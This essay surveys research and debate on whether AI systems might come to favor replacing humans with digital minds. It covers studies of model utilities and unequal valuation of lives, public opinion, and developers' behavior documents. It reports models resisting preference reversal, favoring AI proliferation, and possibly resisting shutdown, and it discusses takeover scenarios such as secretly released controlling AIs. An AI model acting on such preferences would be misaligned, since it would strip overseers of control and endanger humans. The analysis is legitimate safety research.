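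The logarithmic curve also matters for step 3. An AI that added up welfare would value saving 1,000 people ten times as much as saving 100. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds only as much value as going from 10 to 100. The curve may only reflect that models find it easier to tell 10 from 20 than 1,010 from 1,020. But Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. If that is true of gambles with lives, a model with a logarithmic curve would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and flipping a coin to save either 10 or 1,000. Someone who adds up welfare would choose the coin flip because it saves 505 people on average.

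If a powerful AI had separate logarithmic curves for human and digital welfare and added the two utilities together, it would divide resources as Hong's group prioritarianism does with a logarithm, whatever the efficiency of digital minds. With slopes $a_h$ and $a_d$, the best share for humans would be

$$\frac{a_h}{a_h + a_d}.$$

A curve fitted to one group at a time can't show whether models combine groups in this way, so the question remains open.

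### What GPT-4o preferred

The choices followed a pattern. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices the researchers had held back from the fitting, according to the version that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. A program that picked letters at random scored about 50%.

GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked lives in Nigeria and Pakistan highest, and lives in Britain and the United States lowest. The same model may deny having these preferences when asked directly.

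Another test used years of healthy life to compare how GPT-4o weighed the welfare of particular individuals. GPT-4o ranked its own welfare below that of Malala Yousafzai, the campaigner for girls' education, but above that of a middle-class American or Beyoncé. It ranked the welfare of another AI agent well below its own, and above that of only three of the eleven people listed: Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. All three are divisive public figures, so their low ranking may reflect what people write about them more than any general preference for AIs over humans.

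These results are evidence that the models don't care impartially about welfare. An impartial model could prefer to save one group if more welfare was at stake, for example because its members were younger. But Japan and the United States are both rich countries where people live long lives, and no plausible difference in welfare between their citizens is close to a factor of ten. A model also isn't impartial if it values its own healthy years above a stranger's.

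Some unequal treatment is compatible with impartiality. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) compares the compensation that models propose for a one-hour delay in different countries. The amounts differ, which is partly reasonable because wages and living costs do too. Those differences don't justify valuing a saved life more in one country than in another.

Humans wouldn't necessarily be safer with a partial AI, because it might favor AIs. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how far they would spread AIs similar to the model, and found that most models moderately preferred outcomes with higher scores. In some models, the correlation between preference and score was above 50%. An AI with this preference could want to fill the world with digital minds without caring whether they were happy.

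The findings on power are more encouraging. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds. More capable models were more averse to coercive power, though a few capable ones still favored it. Replacing humans by force would require a great deal of coercion, so this aversion would offer some protection if it lasted. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future. Such a model would presumably try as hard to keep any bad values it had as to keep its aversion to coercion.

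### Whether the results held

The first serious challenge was that a prompt about saving 500 people doesn't specify what happens to the people in the other option. A critic who reran the experiment suspected that models were answering as if asked which of two pieces of news they would rather hear. In one of the critic's trials, GPT-4o-mini preferred receiving $30 to the news that a stranger had survived a terminal illness, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, tried the same prompt and found that the model always chose the stranger's survival.

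The critic then reworded the options so that each described who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7, and its rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The revised wording is closer to forcible replacement, in which some beings exist only because others die. Mazeika defended the original wording but reported that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, as an AI deciding the fate of humanity presumably would.

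When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when forced to choose. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts a consistent "A" as an even split, and the utilities then predict the remaining choices better. This seems a good answer to the objection about order, but it doesn't address the objection about wording.

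In June 2026, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues) reported a more thorough test, which gave five models the same choices during different tasks. A model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or have no task. It could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The researchers used 50 outcomes and collected 122,500 choices from each model.

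The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across contexts. The average correlation between the rankings from two contexts was 0.96, where 1 would mean they were identical. But many individual outcomes moved up or down, and the exchange rates changed considerably.

| Model | Outcomes that changed rank between contexts | Highest exchange rate divided by lowest, for a typical pair |
|---|---|---|
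| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Changes of this size wouldn't matter much if digital minds were a thousand times more efficient. But for one in twenty pairs of outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's exchange rate varied more than 75-fold. The rankings were least stable for animals, human lives and the model's own survival, the subjects most relevant to replacement.

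Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the steadiest across contexts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least steady. This is compatible with the earlier finding that larger models are more coherent, because a capable model may answer consistently within one context and also notice more of the differences between contexts, as a person might argue one way in a newspaper and another among friends. Trhlik and colleagues also cite an Anthropic document from April 2026, in which a model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who was asking and how.

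A blogger repeated the exchange-rate test on newer models in late 2025 and found that most of them still valued groups unequally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person about an eighth as much as saving a Black person, and only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating races and sexes equally. In the test on immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other group and "illegal aliens" less than any group except immigration officers, although the two terms refer to largely the same people. At least some of the inequality must therefore be a reaction to favorable or unfavorable wording rather than a judgment about whose welfare counts.

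Preferences about an AI's own situation look even less settled. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested trade-offs specific to AIs and found that coherent preferences were rare. It sorted the models' behavior into four patterns, including a weak trade-off and no trade-off.

The original results have therefore held up in part. Current models have broadly consistent preferences, and many still treat groups unequally. But the exchange rates depend so much on wording and context that "ten American lives for one Japanese life" is not a reliable description of GPT-4o's preferences.

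### Helping everyone and harming some

Utilitarianism combines two attitudes that people often hold separately. Impartial beneficence is the view that we should help everyone equally, even when helping strangers requires a great sacrifice from us. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people to help more. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures the two separately. People rate how much they agree, for example, that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. Among ordinary people, the two attitudes are only weakly related.

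An AI would replace humans by force only if it had impartial beneficence and also accepted instrumental harm. An AI with only impartial beneficence might want fifty million digital minds to exist, but it wouldn't kill five thousand islanders to make room for them. An AI that accepted instrumental harm without impartial beneficence might kill the islanders, but only for the sake of someone it favored.

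In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models on the scale. Most of the models strongly favored impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm, which fits the aversion to coercive power that Mazeika's team found. An AI with both attitudes would be unlikely to replace people by force, but it could still neglect them or replace them gradually.

Models in 2026 still seem to favor impartial beneficence. In May, one tester asked seven of them how a person should give money or choose a career. Their advice about giving was typical of effective altruism. They mostly avoided saying which jobs are most moral until the tester told them to pick an answer even though people disagree. Their career advice was then typical of effective altruism too.

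We should be cautious about all such results. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the way earlier researchers presented the options had distorted their results, and that models' answers were highly sensitive to the form of the prompt. The Oxford scale was also written for people, and its statements are about helping and harming people who already exist, so a model could agree with every statement about beneficence and still assign no value to creating a digital mind.

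### Setting human lives against AI interests

In one of the example prompts that Mazeika and colleagues use to check their method, the choice is between saving an OpenAI model from permanent deletion and saving a child from terminal illness. This compares a human life with an AI's existence, but it involves only one model rather than a large population of happy minds, and preserving a model's file may do nothing for anyone's welfare.

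Trhlik and colleagues report a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6, between preventing AI self-modification and preventing one human death in each of seven world regions. The model ranked preventing self-modification above preventing the death in six of the regions when it was writing a school essay, in two when it was writing for a video blog, and in none in the other three contexts. Even this result is hard to interpret. A badly modified AI might kill many people, so a high ranking for preventing self-modification could reflect concern for humans.

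None of these experiments puts human survival on one side and a larger amount of digital welfare on the other. An experiment that did could start with the islanders and change one detail at a time:

- If the digital minds already exist and will otherwise be switched off, a model that favors them may simply be protecting existing beings. If they don't exist yet, it is also counting possible ones.
- If the islanders die of old age without descendants, instead of at the AI's hands, the model's attitude to killing no longer affects the answer.
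- If the newcomers are happier humans, any preference for AIs as such drops out.
- If the number of newcomers rises from ten thousand to fifty million, a model that adds up welfare should become steadily more willing to replace the islanders. A model with a constraint against killing shouldn't change its answer at all.

If researchers asked a model outright whether it would replace humans with more efficient minds, it would probably refuse to kill anyone. They could instead have it choose between each outcome and unrelated ones, such as curing a disease, and infer its ranking from those choices. They would also need to repeat the test in many contexts, because Claude's answers depended so much on whether it was writing a school essay.

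### Testing choices without asking for opinions

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, argue that asking models about their inner states settles little, because an answer could reflect real insight but could just as well imitate human writing or repeat a script from training. So they instead tested what models choose.

The researchers used activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They derived the pattern from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, such as serenity and dread. In one experiment, a model wrote short descriptions of two imaginary places with meaningless names like "Zone K7", without steering. The researchers then had the model process the same text again, steering it only on the parts about one zone. They turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. Because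 the text was identical in every condition, only the stored traces of the earlier processing could explain differences in the model's choice.

A pleasant pattern reliably made five of the seven models more likely to choose that zone, and an unpleasant one made them less likely. The effect was about the same size when the text described another person's visit. The models also made similar predictions about what a third person would choose, so they apparently treated the zone as good or bad for anyone, not only for themselves. An agent with impartial concern for welfare would need to judge what is good for others, but making such judgments isn't the same as having that concern.

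In a further experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model a tool to control its own steering. The model regularly removed unpleasant patterns, more often when they were stronger, but showed no special tendency to give itself pleasant ones. A future AI whose values had the same imbalance would be more motivated to prevent suffering than to fill the galaxy with happy minds. But one model's treatment of itself is weak evidence about a future AI's values, and Berg and Kaiser don't claim that the model felt anything.

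Stated preferences still have some value as evidence. Berg and Kaiser describe earlier work in which a model's stated preferences about topics often predicted what it would make sacrifices to do in a virtual environment. In other experiments, models gave up points in a game to avoid a penalty that the instructions described as painful. The losses were small and imaginary, but the choices at least required a model to give something up.

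### Whether trained values carry over

Developers can change a model's stated preferences fairly easily. For each question, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play six citizens, with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded their votes. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority on questions it hadn't seen rose from 73% to 91%. But those questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the result doesn't show that the model would match citizens' views on a very different question, such as whether to replace humanity.

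In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that training can have much broader effects. They trained older versions of Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and these models then almost stopped misbehaving in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents that explained how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

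If values can spread this far, a model that learns to care about its users might also come to care about animals and digital minds, which would support step 2. But a model's reluctance to kill, or its respect for what people want, might spread just as far, and then it would have the values that step 5 assumes are missing. The experiment also suggests that it would be a mistake for developers to train a model to give the right answer to Suboptimal Earth, because the model might learn that answer and little else.

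In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the same company, however, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If so, a model might be kind to the people it talks to without having any settled view about beings it could create. Its kindness would be less likely to grow into impartial concern for welfare, which weakens step 2. But its kindness to users would also be a poor guide to how it would treat humans if it no longer had to work with them.

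The two findings are compatible if a model's values generalize further when its training includes reasons as well as examples. If so, a model that learned that killing is wrong because it destroys future happiness might draw a different conclusion about replacing humans than one that learned it is wrong because the victim wants to live.

### From short prompts to real power

The models in these experiments answered questions that looked like questionnaires and had no power over the people they were choosing between. A capable model can presumably infer that its answers won't cause anyone's death. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models follow their utilities in open-ended answers, for instance by asking which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, which is far better than chance,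 but these choices were hypothetical too.

A ranking of outcomes also leaves out rules about how to act. A model that would never kill anyone still has to answer "A" or "B" when a researcher asks which of two worlds it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can represent an absolute rule only awkwardly, with infinite values. Their method could therefore make a model with Barrington's constraint against killing look like one that would replace humans if the numbers were large enough.

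An AI that could replace humanity would also differ from these models in ways that probably affect its choices. It would have far longer to think, and it might have revised the values its developers gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences change when it writes a school essay instead of a Reddit post, so control of the world's power stations could easily change an AI's preferences more. A model that answers in favor of killing people is still worrying, because its developers will have tried to train such answers out. An answer against killing people is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, since almost any model would give it, including one that would act differently once nobody could stop it.

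## What the public, AI developers and their critics say about replacement

Today's models get their values from training that people design, so what later models do about replacement may depend on what their developers believe, and perhaps on what everyone else will tolerate.

### How people judge human extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, though a fair number don't. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and 78% called it bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and a Chinese one about extinction within the next hundred years. Across the samples, 66% to 70% called it bad, 6.5% to 9.1% called it good, and the rest said it would be neither.

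The reasons people endorsed most strongly for considering human extinction bad were that it would end all human progress, break our duty to protect future generations, and hurt the people who died. Digital minds might continue human science, and a painless process would avoid the pain. The duty to future generations is harder to satisfy, unless digital minds count as the next generation. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

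Schubert and colleagues also ran a test based on a comparison by Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Someone who cares mostly about the victims will pick the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths, while someone who cares mostly about humanity's future will pick the second, judging extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups read different versions of the scenario.

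| Version of the story | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors would have built a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The version in which people can't have children is closest to gradual replacement. In Britain, removing the deaths from the story doubled the share of people who cared most about losing the future. The American increase was smaller and could have been due to chance. These percentages don't measure how bad people thought each story was overall, and people may well have found mass infertility less terrible than mass death.

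The results of the utopia version appear to support total utilitarianism, since people minded extinction more when the lost future would have been a happy one. But participants were also told that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, so they may have been concerned about losing humanity rather than happiness. None of the versions included successors to humanity, but researchers could add one in which people stop having children and happy digital minds inherit the world. If people mainly regret the lost happiness, far fewer should find extinction uniquely bad in that version.

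They also asked Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which bears on step 3, where the AI counts beings it could create. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. On average, then, Americans only very weakly endorsed the idea that an AI would need in order to replace us with fifty million new minds.

People have firmer views about whether anyone should build such minds. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on three waves of a survey with 3,500 American responses in total. Moral concern for the welfare of AIs was already high in 2021, and in 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% a ban on AI smarter than humans. These views are consistent, because anyone who thinks software could suffer has a reason not to create software that can. An effective ban on sentient AI would also stop the argument at step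 4, since there would be no digital minds to favor. The opposition extends to uploaded and enhanced humans. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, from the same project, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers, and 71% wanted a global ban on AI-enhanced humans.

More recent polls ask about danger rather than replacement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival, though they worried more about people using AI to hurt others. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top-rated reasons against developing advanced AI. However, the institute campaigns for limits on AI, participants rated reasons from a list, and those worried about replacement may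 have been thinking about jobs.

A poll by Blue Rose Research is more relevant to replacement, because it asked about futures that their supporters consider wonderful. According to *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), the firm asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia, and respondents didn't find those visions desirable. But public dislike changes an AI's values only if developers or governments act on it. Teslo also describes an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable and thinks people should be angry about it. Lin wasn't worried about facing that anger: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." This is one person's remark about jobs, but it suggests how far a developer's choices could differ from what the public wants.

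### The case against utilitarians at AI companies

*Suicidal Compassion: How Utilitarianism at AI Companies Endangers Humanity*, an essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, claims that a large fraction of AI developers are utilitarians or close to it, and that utilitarianism recommends replacing humans once AIs can get more pleasure per watt than humans can. It calls these developers' influence an insider threat and argues that the government should block it once AI can do more of the work of developing AI.

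A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, identifies the essay's author as Dan Hendrycks. The essay recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, a theory that weights others' welfare by how closely they are connected to us. Hendrycks introduced the theory four months earlier in *Eigenism* (2026), which he wrote alone. The essay's text calls it a formal theory that tracks common sense but doesn't say who invented it. Hendrycks's stake in the theory doesn't make the criticism of utilitarianism wrong, but it is a reason to examine Eigenism more closely, especially since the theory has trouble with copied minds, which an AI could easily make.

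The evidence about what employees believe is thin, and consists mostly of their connections to effective altruism. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organizations. The essay also mentions two marriages, and says that effective altruists lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but doesn't name them. People can share a house without sharing a theory of value, and effective altruists need not believe that only total welfare matters.

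The essay has a better argument, which doesn't require anyone to want humans to die. Suppose voters decide that humans should stay in charge of every part of society. A utilitarian at an AI company might think this locks in a future with far less happiness than was possible, and secretly release AIs able to take control. The utilitarian would be accepting the risk of human extinction without aiming for it. As with an AI that bets on sentience, a large enough gain in happiness makes even a small chance of success look worthwhile. This reasoning follows from utilitarianism, but the essay names nobody who has proposed acting on it.

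The nearest thing the essay cites is Matthew Adelstein's *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which argues for giving AIs most high-stakes decisions and for choosing AIs whose values shift as they reflect. The essay leaves out the conditions in the proposal's subtitle, that the AIs must first be aligned, coherent and well tested. But these conditions are less reassuring than they sound, because the tests would examine an AI's values before it takes charge, and the proposal expects those values to change afterward. In terms of the six steps, people would give AIs power (step 6) before knowing how step 2 turns out.

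The essay also objects to how Shulman and Bostrom discuss a division in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. It predicts that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. This may be true of a strict utilitarian, but Shulman has said he isn't one, and he and Bostrom offer the division partly as a hedge against moral error. They also argue that most reasonable moral views face the same problem to some degree. The problem would remain even if AI companies employed no utilitarians, because digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to state aid or natural resources. Humans could then end up with less even if nobody violated anyone's rights.

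In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) make a related criticism of three books on the moral standing of animals and AIs, by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane. They argue that all three writers endorse general principles that could lead us to put human interests far below those of other beings, yet recommend fairly cautious policies. Human authors can decline to follow a principle that far, but an AI trained on the books might take the principles more seriously than the cautious recommendations.

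### How utilitarians and their friends replied

The person who started the forum thread called the essay excellent and told fellow effective altruists to have an answer ready. Others thought it gave a false impression. One pointed out that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian could want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs might have no welfare, live lives full of suffering, or be unable to build a flourishing future. Another argued that anyone who wants blissful AIs still has to solve the alignment problem first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of happiness. This commenter also thought there must be a way to create flourishing AIs without wiping out humanity.

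These replies show that a utilitarian can consistently oppose replacement today, but they depend on doubts about AI that evidence might remove. A utilitarian who became sure that the successors were happy and competent would need some other reason to keep humans. In 2019, several utilitarians on the same forum had already accepted replacement in principle. Still, the doubts are reasonable. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed didn't expect super-beneficiaries to account for much digital welfare within ten years of the first digital mind.

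One commenter complained that the essay treats impartiality as false because its conclusions are unpleasant, and said that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison is a good reason to give sentient AIs some moral weight, but a weaker reason to accept replacement, since ending slavery didn't require anyone to die out to make room for happier people.

### Critch's estimates

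The essay's only figures for how many people in AI accept replacement are estimates it attributes to Andrew Critch. According to these estimates, about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they think AIs will be morally better than us and the universe will gain if they take our place. About 5% think we should go extinct because AI will be fitter for survival.

The essay gives no survey, sample or date for either number, so both are one well-placed person's impressions. It also leaves unclear whether the same person could belong to both groups. Critch runs a company called Encultured AI and works about a day a week at a Berkeley center for AI safety research, so his contacts are unlikely to be a random sample of the profession.

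The estimates also can't support the essay's inference that utilitarian reasoning seems more common among the leaders of AI companies than reasoning about evolutionary fitness, because the estimates are about AI professionals in general. And not everyone in the 10% is a utilitarian. Someone can think AIs will be morally superior because they will lie less and keep their promises, without caring how much pleasure AIs feel.

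Coleman and colleagues found that between 6.5% and 9.1% of ordinary people said human extinction would be good, in response to a question that didn't mention AI. This makes the figures for AI professionals look less remarkable. The questions were worded differently and the two groups may have had different reasons, so we would need to ask both groups the same question before concluding that AI professionals are unusually willing to see humanity end.

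### Successors valued for their intelligence

People who want AIs to inherit the world often aren't concerned with total welfare. The essay calls everyone who thinks AIs should replace humans a "successionist", and distinguishes the utilitarians from the accelerationists, who value intelligence, complexity and energy use. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, says that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't stay attached to the human form. Evidence that AIs feel nothing would give a utilitarian a decisive reason to stop supporting replacement, but it wouldn't affect Verdon's argument, because something can be intelligent without feeling anything.

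Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing reinforcement learning, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it. He thinks our extinction would be OK if we were keeping the universe from being the best it could be. That claim doesn't specify what makes a universe good, so a utilitarian could agree with it. His appeal to inevitability is much weaker, because even if AIs are certain to outcompete us, it doesn't follow that we should want them to.

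Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) retells a story from Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, a Google co-founder, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, would accept successors that were conscious, were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and cared about things like art and philosophy. But AIs won't necessarily have these traits. For example, an AI might study physics because it helps with making things, and never write a song.

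Even then, Alexander would object if they took over by force. He bets that even Page would want to fight back if an alien fleet were on its way to kill us, however conscious and advanced the aliens were. Like Williams's aliens, the example is persuasive largely because it involves self-defense, but Alexander appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, which an AI could respect without any loyalty to humans. His position rules out forcible replacement but leaves room for gradual replacement.

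Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. When the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for humans, the organizer, a market researcher named Dan Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. According to the article, Faggella bases his case for AI successors on consciousness, so he doesn't fit neatly among either the accelerationists or the utilitarians. The attendees came to discuss worthy successors, so their views are little evidence of how common support for replacement is.

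Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label hides a larger group. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as those posthumans are transformed versions of ourselves. They hope an aligned superintelligence will let them merge with machines or upload their minds. An AI that respected existing agents could help people upload if they chose to, since it would be giving them what they want. But there would be a conflict if the uploads needed resources belonging to people who preferred to stay biological.

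Critics have also tried to explain why these ideas spread. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) argues that AI's risks are painful to think about, and that people can relieve the pain by deciding that our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may be true of some people, but they could still be right. One could just as easily say that people reject replacement because their own extinction is painful to think about.

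Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on an essay by David A. Price, who calls people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton and Verdon state their views openly. Others may have become more secretive after Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at Musk's company xAI because of posts about his philosophy of AI. These views may therefore be more common inside the companies than they appear from public statements. Public statements also give little idea of what a company trains its models to value, because a company that parts with an employee over a view is unlikely to deliberately train a model to hold it.

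### What developers write into their models

A developer's published document on how its models should behave is better evidence of the values the developer tries to give them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants Claude to have and why, and Anthropic trains its models on it. The constitution covers some steps of the argument much more fully than others.

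| Step | What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude | Does this block the step? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concern for humans | Care about the people it talks to and those its actions affect | No, it encourages it |
| 2. Valuing welfare wherever it occurs | Consider the interests of non-human beings that matter morally, as one value among many | No, though it resists making welfare the only value |
| 3. Adding welfare up, including possible beings | Stay uncertain between ethical theories, and distrust conclusions that clash badly with widely shared norms, such as the norm against murder | Partly |
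| 4. More welfare from digital minds | Treat the question of its own moral status as open | No |
| 5. Nothing else protects humans | Never help to kill or disempower most of humanity, whatever the argument for doing so | Yes, for most forms of replacement |
| 6. Power to act | Don't undermine human oversight or seek unauthorized power | Yes, if it works |

The document tells Claude to keep to its absolute prohibitions even when it can't answer an argument for breaking them. Claude can find the case for replacement interesting, even plausible, but must still refuse to act on it. The prohibitions limit what Claude does rather than setting a goal for it to achieve, so it can always comply by declining to act. An AI that followed these instructions would be close to Barrington's absolutist AI.

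The prohibition is on killing most of humanity, so it wouldn't by itself protect the five thousand islanders whose land could support fifty million digital minds. They would have to rely on the ordinary norm against murder and on human oversight. A future in which an AI persuades people to have fewer children isn't clearly covered either, because nobody is killed and people might keep their political power until the end. Neglect is harder to classify, because an AI that took the resources people live on would be disempowering them, but one that declined to share new wealth might not be.

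Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic says it hopes that if a true ethics binds every rational agent, Claude will be good by its standards. This resembles Bostrom's proposal to tell an AI to do whatever is right, which worried him because the right action might be to create hedonium. But Anthropic asks Claude to put safety, especially human oversight, ahead of its broader ethical judgments when they conflict. Anthropic describes this priority as suitable for the current period and expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. The protection from step 6 is therefore meant to weaken over time, which would make the absolute prohibitions more important.

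OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, tells the model not to adopt goals of its own, such as self-preservation or gathering resources, beyond those that follow from its instructions. It also says that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behavior is shaped, and it forbids models to help with genocide, whatever their instructions. A model that really had no goals of its own wouldn't care about anyone's welfare for its own sake, so it would never get past step 1. But if it picked up such a concern from human writing anyway, the spec would offer less guidance on how that concern should develop. Anthropic instead accepts the concern and tries to instill other values alongside it.

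The two documents are good evidence of what their developers intended when they wrote them, but they can be rewritten, and neither proves that a model has the values it describes. Anthropic's researchers have found that training on the constitution can improve behavior in unfamiliar situations, but also that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

### Handing decisions to AI

Some writers think AIs would use great power better than some humans would. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought quoted in AI Frontiers, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". He was comparing AIs with a single human who controls the whole world, not with a democracy, and he describes today's AIs as "really nice and ethical". But today's AIs have never held that much power, so their good behavior is weak evidence of how they would use it.

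People could also hand over power without deciding to, because the tasks they give to AIs can add up to something like government. If AIs run the power grid, the hospitals and the farms, people may find it hard to take back control. But all of this concerns only step 6. Someone can want AIs to make most decisions because they expect AIs to look after humans better than humans do, without wanting anybody replaced.

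Whether models have welfare of their own bears more directly on steps 2 and 4. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and opposes treating them as if they had welfare to protect. Another objection to protecting model welfare is that a model might be hard to control if it learned to value its own welfare.

The objection about control applies whether or not AIs are conscious. A model that feels nothing could still learn to act as though its interests counted, and might then resist being switched off or retrained. If it also concluded that the interests of millions of its copies counted equally, it would have much of the argument for favoring digital minds over people. This is a reasonable worry about what to put in training data, and Anthropic does train Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as an open question.

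Researchers could test whether learning that its welfare matters changes how a model responds to shutdown by training two models that differ only in that lesson and then trying to shut both down. Acting on Suleyman's view could also do harm if he is wrong about consciousness. Developers who trained models to deny having feelings might be teaching models that can suffer to say that they can't, which would destroy some of the evidence needed to find out whether they do.
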